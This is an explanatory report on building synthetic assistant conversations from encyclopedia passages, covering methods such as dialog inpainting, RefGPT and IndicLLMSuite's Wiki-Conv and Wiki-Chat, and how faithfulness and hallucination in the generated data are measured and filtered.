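# Grounding synthetic training conversations in encyclopedia passages

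## Why conversations written by models contain invented facts

Synthetic training conversations are dialogues between a user and an assistant that one language model, the *generator*, writes and another, the *student*, learns from. Generators invent facts, and the student imitates whatever the generator wrote, true or false. Many developers try to keep out invented facts through *grounding*, which means giving the generator a source text, often a Wikipedia passage, and requiring its statements to come from that text. Grounding keeps conversations close to their sources, but it gives much less assurance that the student won't invent facts, because a student can learn to guess from conversations that contain almost no false sentences.

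The student learns by supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage comes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers therefore collect prompts together with the answers they would like to see, and train the model further to reproduce those answers. For each example the training program computes a loss:

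loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens of the desired answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each answer token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so if the desired answer contains a wrong date of birth, training makes that date more probable, just as it would a correct one.

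Writing those answers by hand is slow. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), a project to build training data for 22 Indian languages, gives the sizes of the best-known human-written sets. Around 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote the nearly 15,000 instructions in Dolly, about three each. Volunteers on the OpenAssistant project wrote 10,000 conversations in 35 languages, an average of fewer than 300 per language. Specialised subjects cost more. *RefGPT* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that long dialogues in a professional field need crowdworkers with professional knowledge, whom most developers cannot afford.

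*IndicLLMSuite* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in developing models for the languages of the Indian subcontinent, which more than 1.4 billion people speak. As of early 2024, developers of English models could use an existing model to write their training data. Assamese and Odia had no model good enough to do this, and nobody could build one without the training data.

### From a short seed to a long dialogue

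Early generation methods start from very few human-written examples. *Self-Instruct* (2022) begins with 175 tasks that people wrote, 25 of them classification tasks. A model reads examples from this pool and writes new instructions with answers, which go back into the pool for the next round, until it holds about 52,000 instructions. The original tasks are meant to encourage variety and show what a correct solution looks like. *REFINE-AF* (2025) still started from the same 175 tasks.

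*Baize* (2023) produces multi-turn dialogues by having one model generate both the user and assistant turns about a seed topic. *UltraChat*, from the same year, is similar but uses a separate model interface for each role. Baize yielded about 115,000 dialogues and UltraChat 1.5 million, far more than the volunteers produced.

The facts in all this text have to come from somewhere. In the part of UltraChat that Yang and colleagues measured, an assistant turn averages 208 tokens and a dialogue runs to between three and seven turns, so one dialogue holds roughly 600 to 1,450 tokens of assistant prose. A seed such as "the history of lighthouses" names a subject and contains no facts about it. Yang and colleagues argue that the generator must then recite from memory, and that recitation is where the false statements get in. Length makes things worse, in their account, because a request for longer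 answers from a method like Self-Instruct also brings more severe hallucination. (They went on to compare the truthfulness of such dialogues with that of their own grounded ones.)

The argument applies mainly to questions about the world, which are the kind an encyclopedia covers. Many training prompts need no outside facts. A request to shorten a paragraph or to sort a review as positive or negative includes the text it needs, so a short seed does no harm. Even for questions about the world, a short seed would be harmless if the generator's memory were good enough.

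### How reliable recall is now

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of a model inventing facts. Asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced a short biography that described him as a former Go champion and listed his posts at several conferences. Cho himself identified the false statements. The conferences are real and the field is right, so a reader who did not know Cho would have had little reason to doubt the biography. If it were included in a fine-tuning set, a model would be trained to treat it as a desired answer, false statements included.

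Models recall far more in late 2026, but some of the strongest still guess freely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines them, accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

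The hallucination rate therefore covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 50%, although it gives false answers to only 20% of all the questions.

Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. A model can evidently answer more questions correctly and still become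 worse at declining those it can't answer. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon, but its hallucination rate was nearly three times as high.

These numbers don't carry over directly to generators, because the questions are hard by design. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the set in October, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. A generator writing about the Eiffel Tower will do much better than one answering obscure questions of law. A generator that writes both sides of a dialogue also chooses the questions, and may drift towards what it can recall. But Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 (correct answers minus incorrect ones, per hundred questions) and its 50% rate imply that about 65 answers in a hundred were right and 17 were wrong. On less familiar subjects, that is too many errors for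 a training set that nobody will check by hand.

Models may invent facts partly because of how they are evaluated. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests that count correct answers but don't penalize wrong ones reward models, and the laboratories training them, for attempting every question. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly. The leading models are now much more likely to answer correctly than to hallucinate.

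### Faithful and factual

Grounding means that a model writes from a passage it has been given instead of from memory. The idea is older than the models that now generate synthetic conversations. Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset that Emily Dinan and colleagues published in 2019, consists of conversations between pairs of people. One person in each pair had Wikipedia passages to draw on, and the other asked questions and chatted. A grounded generator writes both sides of the conversation, drawing on a passage in the same way.

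How far this helps depends on the passage. Yang and colleagues concede that the credibility of the reference sets the upper limit on the truthfulness of the dialogue. Two words keep the issues apart. A statement is *faithful* if the given source supports it, whether or not it is true. It is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source says so. Suppose the passage reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1899." The tower in fact opened in 1889. All four combinations can then occur:

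| | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The tower stands in Paris." | "The tower opened in 1899." |
| **Not faithful** | "The tower opened in 1889." | "The tower is made of aluminium." |

The bottom left cell covers the case where the passage gives the wrong year and the generator produces the right one from its training, without noting the correction. This breaks the grounding rule, and an automatic faithfulness check would reject the correct sentence and keep one that repeated the passage's error. Developers accept this because they cannot tell in advance which departures from the passage are corrections and which are inventions.

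Researchers use the word *hallucination* for two kinds of failure. Artificial Analysis counts false answers, while an audit of grounded conversations usually counts statements that the passage does not support, some of which will be true.

Counting of either kind needs a unit, since one long sentence can be right in four places and wrong in a fifth. The usual unit is the *atomic fact*, a single short claim that a person or a model can check separately. Sewon Min and colleagues built the FActScore on it in 2023:

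FActScore of an answer = atomic facts that the reference supports ÷ all atomic facts in the answer

The sentence "Marie Curie came from Warsaw, moved to France, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and taught at Oxford" contains five atomic facts: her origin, the move, each of the two prizes, and the post at Oxford. Wikipedia supports the first four but not the fifth, because she taught in Paris. The score is therefore 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

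An answer that gave only the physics prize would score 100%, because FActScore measures precision, not coverage. In its original form, it also leaves questions the model declined to answer out of the model's average. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less, which is sometimes an improvement and sometimes an evasion. The number of facts per answer and the rate of abstention help to distinguish the two. Strictly speaking, the score measures whether an answer is faithful to the reference, usually Wikipedia, rather than whether it is true.

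### Where the passage goes afterwards

The generator always has the passage when it writes a grounded conversation, but the student may train on that conversation without it. In *open-book training*, the developer leaves the passage in the student's prompt with the question. In *closed-book training*, the developer removes the passage, so the student gets only the question and the answer. The answer may be identical in both cases, and then only x differs in the loss given earlier.

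Whether the passage stays in the prompt during training changes what the student learns. With the passage there, the student can lower its loss by finding the answer and restating it. Without it, the student has to produce the answer from its weights. If pretraining already taught it that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, the example reinforces that fact. If the example concerns the opening year of a provincial railway station that the student cannot recall, training still pushes it to state a specific year. Enough examples like that can teach it to guess, even when each conversation is faithful to the passage it was written from.

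One collection can contain both arrangements. Yang and colleagues also generated conversations about programming, using code from GitHub instead of encyclopedia passages. For dialogues that discuss a piece of code, they pasted the code into the user's first question, so it is part of the text the student is trained on. For dialogues in which the user asks for a new program, the generator had the reference code but the imagined user doesn't know about it, so the conversation contains the assistant's answer without its source.

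With either kind of training, the system that deploys the student may also look up documents when a user asks a question and add them to the prompt. This is retrieval at answer time.

| | Generator writes | Student trains | User asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-book training** | Passage present | Passage present | Depends on the system |
| **Closed-book training** | Passage present | Passage absent | Depends on the system |
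| **Retrieval at answer time** | No generator needed | Passage optional | System fetches a passage |

Shuster and colleagues gave an early demonstration of retrieval in open-ended conversation in 2021. In the basic design, a retriever turns the dialogue so far into a vector, compares it with precomputed vectors for a large store of documents, and passes the closest matches to the model that writes the reply. The best versions produced over 60% fewer hallucinated responses than models without retrieval. Scores for knowledgeability rose by 70% on test data like the training data and by 85% on unfamiliar topics. The larger gain on unfamiliar topics would be expected if the documents supply facts missing from the model's weights.

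These models were small by present standards (one of them, BART-Large, has 400 million parameters), so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what a current system would show. They also had retrieved documents in their input during training, so the 60% reflects both looking things up when answering and having been trained with the documents. It is not evidence about a student model that learned the same answers without the passage.

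## How an encyclopedia passage is turned into a conversation

A Wikipedia passage contains answers but no questions, so a developer turning it into a training conversation has to supply the questions, choose which facts the answers will use, and decide how freely the generator may reword them or add to them. Published methods range from copying the passage word for word to letting the generator fetch more text as it writes. They differ most in what input the generator receives at each call (one request to a model and its reply).

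### Copied answers, invented questions

The most cautious method leaves the passage as it is. Dai, Chaganty and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Inpainting*, treated an article as one side of a conversation. They compare the task to overhearing one end of a phone call and guessing what the person at the other end said. The article's sentences become the writer's utterances, and a model called the inpainter guesses what a reader asked before each one. (In image processing, inpainting means filling in a missing part of a picture.)

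To train the inpainter, they took existing dialogues, hid one utterance at random in each, and had the model restore it. If a dialogue d consists of utterances u₁ to uₙ, and uₜ is the hidden one, the loss is

loss = − Σ_d Eₜ [ log p(uₜ | u₁ … uₜ₋₁, ◇, uₜ₊₁ … uₙ) ]

where ◇ marks the gap and E averages over the random choice of t. This resembles the fine-tuning loss given earlier, except that the model can also read what comes after the gap. It needs that ability, because its job will be to write questions for answers that already exist. Dai and colleagues started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model.

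To convert an article, they split each passage into sentences s₁, s₂ and so on, and kept at most six. In front they put a greeting in which an automated assistant offers to answer questions about the article's title. Without the greeting, the inpainter would have no hint that the other speaker should ask anything. Since it had learned to fill only one gap at a time, it works through the passage in order:

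| Call | Input to the inpainter | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | greeting, ◇, s₁ | question q₁ |
| 2 | greeting, q₁, s₁, ◇, s₂ | question q₂ |
| 3 | greeting, q₁, s₁, q₂, s₂, ◇, s₃ | question q₃ |

The input to each call includes the sentence that will serve as the answer, but none of the sentences after it. Dai and colleagues ran this process on 11.4 million passages from 5.9 million English Wikipedia articles to produce WikiDialog, a dataset with 56.1 million questions.

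Every sentence on the assistant's side of such a dialogue is copied from the passage, so none can be invented. But an answer may not fit its question, since nobody wrote it with that question in mind. Human raters judged dialogues from 200 passages. With the inpainter trained on the widest mix of dialogues, they found 74.6% of the questions sufficiently or perfectly answered, and nearly all the rest incompletely answered. The figure was 76.4% for OR-QuAC, a collection of dialogues that people wrote about the same passages. Raters found 39.8% of the OR-QuAC questions perfectly answered, compared with 24.4% of the inpainter's.

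The questions have no such guarantee, since the inpainter makes them up. One generated question was whether a song had gone straight to number one, which is harmless. But a question can just as easily assume something the passage doesn't mention, and the copied answer will neither confirm nor correct it. A student model trained on many such exchanges might learn to leave false premises uncorrected.

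Encyclopedia sentences also vary in how well they work as answers, because some are full of information and others only connect the sentences around them. To address this weakness in WikiDialog, *Synthesizing Conversations from Unlabeled Documents using Automatic Response Segmentation* (2024) adds a step that automatically divides the document into responses, and makes some changes to the inpainting. Other papers use WikiDialog's method largely unchanged. *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* (2023), for example, describes the same gap-by-gap procedure, with an agent and a user in place of the writer and the reader.

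Dai and colleagues used WikiDialog to train retrievers, along with rerankers, which put a retriever's results in order. Each training example paired a conversation, cut off after a question, with the sentences of the passage that the conversation had not yet used. Leaving in the used sentences would have let the retriever succeed by spotting copied text. The retrievers improved considerably, but this does not show whether a student trained to produce the answers would invent fewer facts, and Dai and colleagues left answering models to future work.

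A looser method fixes the order of the facts but not their wording. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Synthetic Data Generation Framework for Grounded Dialogues*, use simple rules to arrange pieces of knowledge, from Wikipedia pages for example, into a sequence. T5 then turns the sequence into a dialogue step by step. Separate filters discard incoherent sequences and incoherent utterances. Training on the synthetic dialogues improved reply-writing models on two public benchmarks, whether human-written training data was plentiful or scarce.

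### The whole dialogue in one call

A sentence from Wikipedia rarely reads like something an assistant would say. By 2023, chat models could rewrite a passage as a fluent conversation, producing both speakers' lines at once. But because the model writes the answers rather than copying them from the passage, they are no longer guaranteed to match it.

Yang and colleagues built RefGPT around this kind of call. Their factual dataset has 50,000 English dialogues based on Wikipedia and 50,000 Chinese ones based on the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. Many articles in both encyclopedias cover subjects that few people ask about, so they removed those first. For each article, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo "Do you know xxx?", with the article's title in place of the x's, and dropped the article if the reply was no.

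The filter takes little compute but is rough. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge, and they recommend using page visits instead. It also tests only whether the model recognises a title, and a model may well recognise the name of a provincial railway station without being able to give the year it opened. Finally, the filter tests GPT-3.5-turbo, whereas closed-book training depends on the student model's knowledge.

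The next step is a template for the dialogue. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a specific number of turns, the models often produced the wrong number, but both were good at filling in blanks. So the prompt contains a numbered slot for every utterance, with markers for the start and end of the conversation. Each slot has a word count, drawn at random from a bell curve (for example, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 50), and may also specify a style or a type of question. In one sample template, the user asks a 100-word question and gets a 200-word answer, then asks a 150-word follow-up from the perspective of real life and gets a 100-word answer, and finally asks a 50-word question and gets a 150-word answer.

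Even so, GPT-3.5-turbo did not always follow the template. At best, it did so in 97.4% of attempts at three-turn dialogues with 100-word answers, and in 86.5% of attempts at five-turn dialogues with 600-word answers.

To keep long answers from outrunning their source, Yang and colleagues discard any reference shorter than 80% of the dialogue it is supposed to support:

length of reference ≥ 0.8 × required length of dialogue

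If the count covers both speakers, the sample template comes to 750 words and needs a reference of at least 600 words. The length rule ensures that the generator has enough material, but doesn't prevent it from adding material from elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues later tried references a quarter as long as the required dialogue, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly wrote shorter answers instead of padding them, so the rule may be stricter than necessary.

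The prompt does not forbid outside facts. Its instructions are to expand on the reference "and its relevant topic", and to make each answer as detailed as possible, with further explanations or examples. In practice the generator still kept close to the reference, and an audit by Yang and colleagues found very few errors.

The prompt forbids phrases such as "according to the above information" in the conversation. This matters more for the student than for the generator, because without such phrases the finished dialogue shows no trace of its source and the assistant appears to answer from memory, as the student must in closed-book training.

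RefGPT generates each dialogue in one model call, while UltraChat makes two calls per turn, one for each speaker, and repeats the conversation so far in each call. The English answers in RefGPT's factual set average 269.5 tokens, almost exactly the length of ChatGPT's answers in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish. Yang and colleagues checked the dialogues but did not train a student model on them.

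*IndicLLMSuite* uses a simpler version of the one-call method to build the Wiki-Conv dataset. Its developers collected English Wikipedia articles about India and cut them into passages of around 1,000 words. They also collected the articles' infoboxes, the tables of labelled facts at the top right of many Wikipedia pages. They then gave Llama 2 70B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, either a passage or an infobox and asked it to write a complete conversation of five or six turns.

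This prompt doesn't set word counts or styles, but it is stricter than RefGPT's about content. The conversation must always be about the given text, and the assistant must always base its responses on it. The developers then removed noisy conversations and translated the rest. The average conversation has 9.14 turns, well over the number they asked for, and they don't explain the difference.

### Two simulated speakers

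When one call produces the whole dialogue, the generator writes each question while already planning the answer. The same developers also built Wiki-Chat, in which separate calls play the user and the assistant, as in UltraChat. The important change from UltraChat is that every call includes the Wikipedia text. The procedure has four roles:

- The Intent model receives the passage and the article's title, and lists five things a user might want from a conversation about them. If nothing suitable comes to mind, it may return an empty list.
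- The Init User model receives the passage and one of these intents, and writes the opening question or instruction. It must not mention the passage.
- The Assistant model receives the passage and the conversation so far, and writes the reply.
- The Next User model receives the passage and the conversation so far, and writes the next question or instruction.

The user and assistant calls alternate until the conversation reaches a randomly chosen length of one to five turns. A conversation of n turns takes one call for the intents, n for the user and n for the assistant, or 2n + 1 in all. Every call includes the passage.

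All that repetition uses up a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The developers ran the procedure with two models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. If all lengths from one to five turns are equally likely, conversations should average three turns. Mixtral's averaged 2.99, but Llama's averaged only 2.59 because Llama 2, with its smaller window, failed on the longer ones. Llama's answers were longer, averaging 280 words to Mixtral's 189.

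Real users ask questions because they haven't read the article. A simulated user with the passage in its prompt will tend to ask questions that the passage can answer, so the student is trained on few examples of the assistant saying that it doesn't know. None of the four prompts counters this with an instruction to ask questions that the passage leaves open.

The user models also did not always write as a user would. Some messages began with phrases such as "Sure! Here is something a user may ask", and others told the user what to do ("Ask the assistant …") instead of asking a question. The developers cut the opening phrases, filtered out the instructions and removed duplicates within conversations. These steps make the dialogues look natural, but none of them checks the answers against the passage.

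Finally, the developers translated the Wiki-Chat and Wiki-Conv conversations into 14 Indian languages and then produced a second version of each translation in Roman script. Their software picks out the sentences of a conversation, leaves lists and formatting in place, and sends each sentence to a translation model separately. This preserves the layout, but the model receives a sentence such as "It opened in 1943" without the sentence that says what "it" is, which can matter in a language where the verb has to agree with the noun. Translation could therefore introduce errors into a conversation that was faithful in English. The developers report no comparison of the translated conversations with the original passages.

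### Infoboxes and prose

The two datasets came from the same encyclopedia and largely the same generator, yet the conversations are very different. The figures from *IndicLLMSuite* are averages, with lengths in words:

| | Wiki-Conv | Wiki-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 144,000 | 202,000 |
| Turns per conversation | 9.14 | 2.8 |
| Length of a user's utterance | 7.09 | 23 |
| Length of an assistant's answer | 11.22 | 227.75 |
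| Lexical diversity score | 23.17 | 56.67 |

A typical Wiki-Conv conversation contains about 100 words of answers (number of turns multiplied by answer length), and a typical Wiki-Chat conversation contains about 640. For a 1,000-word passage, a Wiki-Conv conversation therefore covers a few facts, while a Wiki-Chat conversation covers much of the text.

An infobox suits short questions and answers. Each row pairs a label with a value, and the label turns into a question almost mechanically, so "Opened" becomes "When did it open?" The answer is the value with a few words around it, which leaves little room to add anything and makes it easy to check against a single row. But an infobox contains no reasons and seldom a story, and the same labels recur in thousands of articles about bridges, politicians or films. A student trained on such conversations would see the same few questions repeatedly.

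Prose supplies the causes, sequences, comparisons and exceptions that the table leaves out, so it can support "why" and "how" questions and answers of several paragraphs. An eleven-word answer may contain one or two atomic facts and a 228-word answer a dozen or more, so the longer answer is much more likely to contain a mistake, even if each fact is equally reliable.

Wiki-Conv mixes conversations based on infoboxes with conversations based on passages, and the developers don't give separate figures for the two. Requesting a whole conversation in one call may therefore contribute as much to its short answers as the infoboxes do. Yang and colleagues observed that asking for a whole dialogue at once tends to shorten the answers, so they added word counts.

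The lexical diversity score roughly measures how long a text runs before it starts to repeat its words. Wiki-Chat scores about as well as the prompts and answers in the suite's other conversational sets, including translated versions of OpenAssistant (59.75) and Dolly (47.23). Wiki-Conv's low score is harder to interpret, because an eleven-word answer has little room for variety.

The paper does not report how often the answers depart from their passages, and it gives no hallucination rate for Wiki-Conv or Wiki-Chat. The developers write that grounding Wiki-Chat in Wikipedia reduces the risk of hallucinated conversations, but this is their reason for the design, not a measured result. They also did not train a student model on the suite. They leave evaluating trained models and studying how the synthetic data affects performance to future research.

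### An example: the Howrah Bridge

Wiki-Conv draws on articles like Wikipedia's entry on the Howrah Bridge in the Indian state of West Bengal. The article's infobox, roughly 120 words long, lists details including the river the bridge crosses (the Hooghly), its official name (Rabindra Setu), material (steel), total length (705 metres), years of construction (1936 to 1942) and opening date (3 February 1943). According to the opening paragraph, which is just under 90 words long, the bridge replaced a pontoon bridge at the same location and was originally named the New Howrah Bridge. It was renamed after the poet Rabindranath Tagore in 1965, but people still commonly use the old name.

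Suppose a generator receives only the infobox and the opening paragraph. The three-turn dialogue below is an example invented for this report. The source text does not support the sentence in bold.

| Question | Answer | Support in the source |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Howrah Bridge open, and what river does it cross? | It opened on 3 February 1943. It crosses the Hooghly River in West Bengal, India. | Infobox for the date, paragraph for the state, both for the river |
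| Why does it also have the name Rabindra Setu? | That became its official name on 14 June 1965, in honour of the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore. People still commonly call it the Howrah Bridge. | Paragraph for the date and the common name, both for Tagore |
| What stood there before it, and how did the city celebrate the opening? | It replaced a pontoon bridge at the same location. **The government held no formal opening, because it feared attacks by Japanese planes.** | Paragraph for the pontoon bridge, nothing for the sentence in bold |

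The bold sentence reads just like the others. The error starts with the question, which assumes a celebration that isn't in the source. Under the rules, the generator should have answered that the source doesn't describe the opening, but it used information from its training instead.

The Wikipedia article gives the same account of the opening further down, in a part that the generator didn't receive. The sentence that the generator produced from memory is therefore unfaithful to the source passage but, if the article is right, factually correct. An automatic check would reject it if given only the infobox and opening paragraph but accept it if given the full article, so the result depends on where the developer cut the text.

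The infobox alone supports all of the first answer except the name of the state. For the second answer, it gives the official name and the man the name honours, but doesn't mention the change or its date. An answer that faithfully copies the infobox can also go out of date. Next to the start of construction, the page shows "90 years ago", which the site's software recalculates each year. In a training conversation, that figure would be wrong by the following year.

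Dialog inpainting could not have produced the bold sentence from this paragraph, because it would use the paragraph's own five sentences as the answers. It would have to generate a question for each one, including "It is still popularly known as the Howrah Bridge." It could not use the infobox either, because a table has no sentences to copy.

Under the 80% rule, the source's roughly 200 words would allow a dialogue of about 250 words. The dialogue in the illustration has only around 100 and still went wrong, so having enough source text doesn't prevent questions that the text doesn't answer. An average Wiki-Chat conversation, at about 700 words for both speakers, would need a source almost three times as long as this one.

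### Fetching more passages during the dialogue

If the generator could have looked up the rest of the article, it would have found text to support its answer. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) at IBM built a method that searches before each reply, as many deployed assistants do. The generator is a version of Mixtral 8x7B trained to follow instructions. The search covers 11,377,951 Wikipedia passages from the same collection that Dai and colleagues used.

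To start a dialogue, the generator reads a single document and writes the user's first question. The retriever then fetches the k passages that best match the question, where the developer sets k, and the generator answers from those passages. The answer uses the original document only if the search returns it, so the question and answer may be based on different text, as they may be when a real user asks a search-based assistant a question.

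From the second turn on, three steps repeat. Let h be the conversation so far and P the pool of passages that the retriever has returned. For turn i:

qᵢ = generator(hᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₋₁)

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ ∪ retriever(qᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

aᵢ = generator(qᵢ, hᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ)

The generator writes the user's question from the conversation and the passages already in the pool. The retriever searches again, using the new question and the conversation, and adds any passages the pool lacks. The generator then answers from the enlarged pool. At the end, the procedure returns both the dialogue and the pool, so a developer can put the passages into the student's prompt. Lee and colleagues also have a simpler version for single documents, in which all questions and answers come from the same text.

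In the Howrah example, a question about the opening would probably retrieve the paragraph that describes it. The search might also return text about other bridges over the Hooghly, and the generator would have to avoid mixing up the bridges. As the pool grows, a claim can more easily pass the "supported by the source" test, because any passage in the pool can support it. In most of these dialogues, the passages together are more than two and a half times as long as the documents in the comparable single-document set.

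Lee and colleagues also control what the user asks. An opening question is one of four types: direct, comparative, aggregate (combining information from several places) or unanswerable. Later questions may follow up on an answer, ask for clarification or correct a misunderstanding. When the prompt named a type and gave the generator three examples, only 5% of the questions came out as intended. Prompts that took the generator through the document step by step, with separate instructions for each type, raised the share to over 90%.

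The answer prompts are much stricter than RefGPT's. The generator has to explain where the answer is in the documents, write the answer using no outside facts, check that the answer agrees with the explanation, and list sentences from the documents as evidence. If the documents don't contain the answer, the output has to state that. The same model then acts as a judge and removes answers it classifies as incorrect.

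Unanswerable questions address the gap that Wiki-Chat leaves. To write one, the generator makes up a paragraph on a related subject that the document is unlikely to contain, and asks a question about it. The correct reply is that the document doesn't have the information. This works for a single document because the generator has its contents. It is harder in the version with a search, because a retriever always returns something, and there is no way to tell beforehand whether the answer will be in it. Lee and colleagues didn't solve this problem, and for the search-based dataset they reused unanswerable questions written from single documents.

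Unlike Yang and colleagues or the Indian dataset teams, they also trained student models. They fine-tuned Merlinite-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat and tested them on four sets of human-written conversations about documents. On answerable questions, training on the synthetic dialogues mostly gave better results than training on the human-written ones.

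## How faithful the generated conversations are to their passages

Yang and colleagues compared generated conversations with their source passages to learn how often the generator strayed from the passage. They tested RefGPT and two methods that work without a passage, Self-Instruct and Baize. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote about each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages using all three methods. For RefGPT, the model received the passage. For the other two, it instead received a question that GPT-4 had written so that the passage contained the answer. With Self-Instruct, the model read three sample questions and answers about other passages, then answered once. With Baize, it used the question to start a conversation with itself.

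GPT-4 then compared each dialogue with its passage, and a single error failed the whole dialogue. Two people did the same for 50 dialogues per method.

| Method | Free of errors according to GPT-4 (1,000 dialogues) | Free of errors according to people (50 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| RefGPT | 97.5% | 98% |
| Self-Instruct | 50.2% | 54% |
| Baize | 47.2% | 50% |

The two sets of verdicts agree, but the human verdicts cover only 50 dialogues. Of these, 49 passed, giving a score of 98%, but with so small a sample the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. The audit also doesn't cover the dialogues that Yang and colleagues released, because GPT-4 wrote those and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the ones in the test. If 2.5% of the 100,000 released dialogues also failed, 2,500 of them would contain at least one error.

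The errors can be small. In one passage, the basketball player R. J. Hampton Jr. announces a transfer to Montverde Academy in Florida, then decides to return to Little Elm. In the generated dialogue, he transfers to Montverde and earns honours there. The passage mentions both the player and the school, so a check that only looked for names missing from the passage would not have caught the error.

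Yang and colleagues also tested shorter and noisier passages, generating 1,000 three-turn dialogues for each setting and requesting 300 words per answer. When the passage was as long as the answers combined (900 words), 96.5% of the dialogues passed. At half that length 96.2% passed, and at a quarter, where the generator cut its answers short, 97.3% passed. Differences this small could be due to chance. Adding nonsense HTML tags, like those left by careless web scraping, did slightly more damage. The pass rate fell from 96.5% without noise to 96.2% with 10% noise and 94.8% with 20%. But HTML tags are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues didn't test a stray paragraph about a different basketball player, which would be harder to handle.

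### What the judge counted as an error

The gap between 97.5% and about 50% reflects agreement with the passage, though Yang and colleagues present it as a difference in factual accuracy. Their judge had only the passage to check against, and they took any failure to align with it as a sign of factual error. That rule suits a generator that has read the same passage, but it can penalise the other two methods for correct statements, like the one about the missing ceremony at the Howrah Bridge.

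Baize conversations are more at risk of straying from the passage than Self-Instruct ones, because only the first question comes from the passage. Later turns can drift to topics the passage doesn't cover, where even accurate answers would fail a strict check against the passage.

About half of the ungrounded dialogues departed from the passage at least once. The share that contained a false statement is probably lower, but nobody measured it. The human verdicts don't measure it either, because the two people worked from the same passages. A fairer test would have checked every claim against the whole encyclopedia or the open web.

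This objection doesn't invalidate RefGPT's own score, as long as the score is read as a measure of faithfulness. A model that was modest even by 2023 standards kept whole dialogues consistent with a passage about 39 times out of 40.

### From dialogues to single claims

A pass mark for whole dialogues also exaggerates the difference between methods. Suppose that a dialogue makes n claims and that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Then

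share of faultless dialogues = (1 − e)ⁿ, and so e = 1 − (share of faultless dialogues)^(1/n)

With 20 claims per dialogue, RefGPT's dialogue accuracy of 97.5% implies that about 0.13% of its claims are wrong, and Baize's 47.2% implies about 3.7%. An error rate below 4% per claim can therefore leave errors in about half of the dialogues.

The assumption of 20 claims per dialogue is convenient but unlikely to hold for both methods. In the released datasets, a RefGPT answer is about six times as long as a Baize answer, and the dialogues have similar numbers of turns. If a RefGPT dialogue made 40 claims and a Baize dialogue made eight, the error rates per claim would be 0.06% and 9%, and the ratio between them would be about five times as large as with 20 claims each.

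Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because one mistake tends to lead to others. For example, the false claim that Hampton transferred to Montverde led to false claims about honours he won there. If each of the 25 faulty dialogues in a thousand contained five wrong claims, 125 claims out of 20,000 would be wrong, or 0.6%. That is five times what the formula gives for the same pass rate. For a student that learns from every sentence, the number of wrong claims probably matters more than the number of faulty dialogues, but a pass rate doesn't show how many wrong claims there are.

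### Filters and what they let through

A developer can try to catch the generator's mistakes before the student trains on them. *Achieving Human Parity in Content-Grounded Datasets Generation* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) describes Genie, a method that generates questions with long answers from a passage and then runs three checks on each result.

The first check discards examples with missing parts, examples under ten words, and answers more than one and a half times as long as the passage. The second check tests faithfulness. It uses an *entailment model*, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Here the first text is the passage and the second is the generated example. An example should fail if it contradicts the passage or adds something the passage neither states nor implies. The third check scores general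 quality, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers.

Annotators rated a random sample of 100 questions, drawn from the data before and after filtering:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Question is relevant to the passage | 67% | 92% |
| Answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% |
| Answer is faithful to the passage | 53% | 76% |

The filters clearly help. These percentages imply that a faithful answer was about 2.8 times as likely to survive as an unfaithful one. But the annotators found problems in 24% of the surviving answers, all of which the entailment model had accepted.

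Interviews with the annotators suggest that the remaining errors got past the filter because they were often subtle. The entailment model scores each example as a whole, so one wrong detail in a long and otherwise sound answer may barely change the score. In some cases the generator had added information that later proved correct, and a stricter filter would remove those answers along with the false ones.

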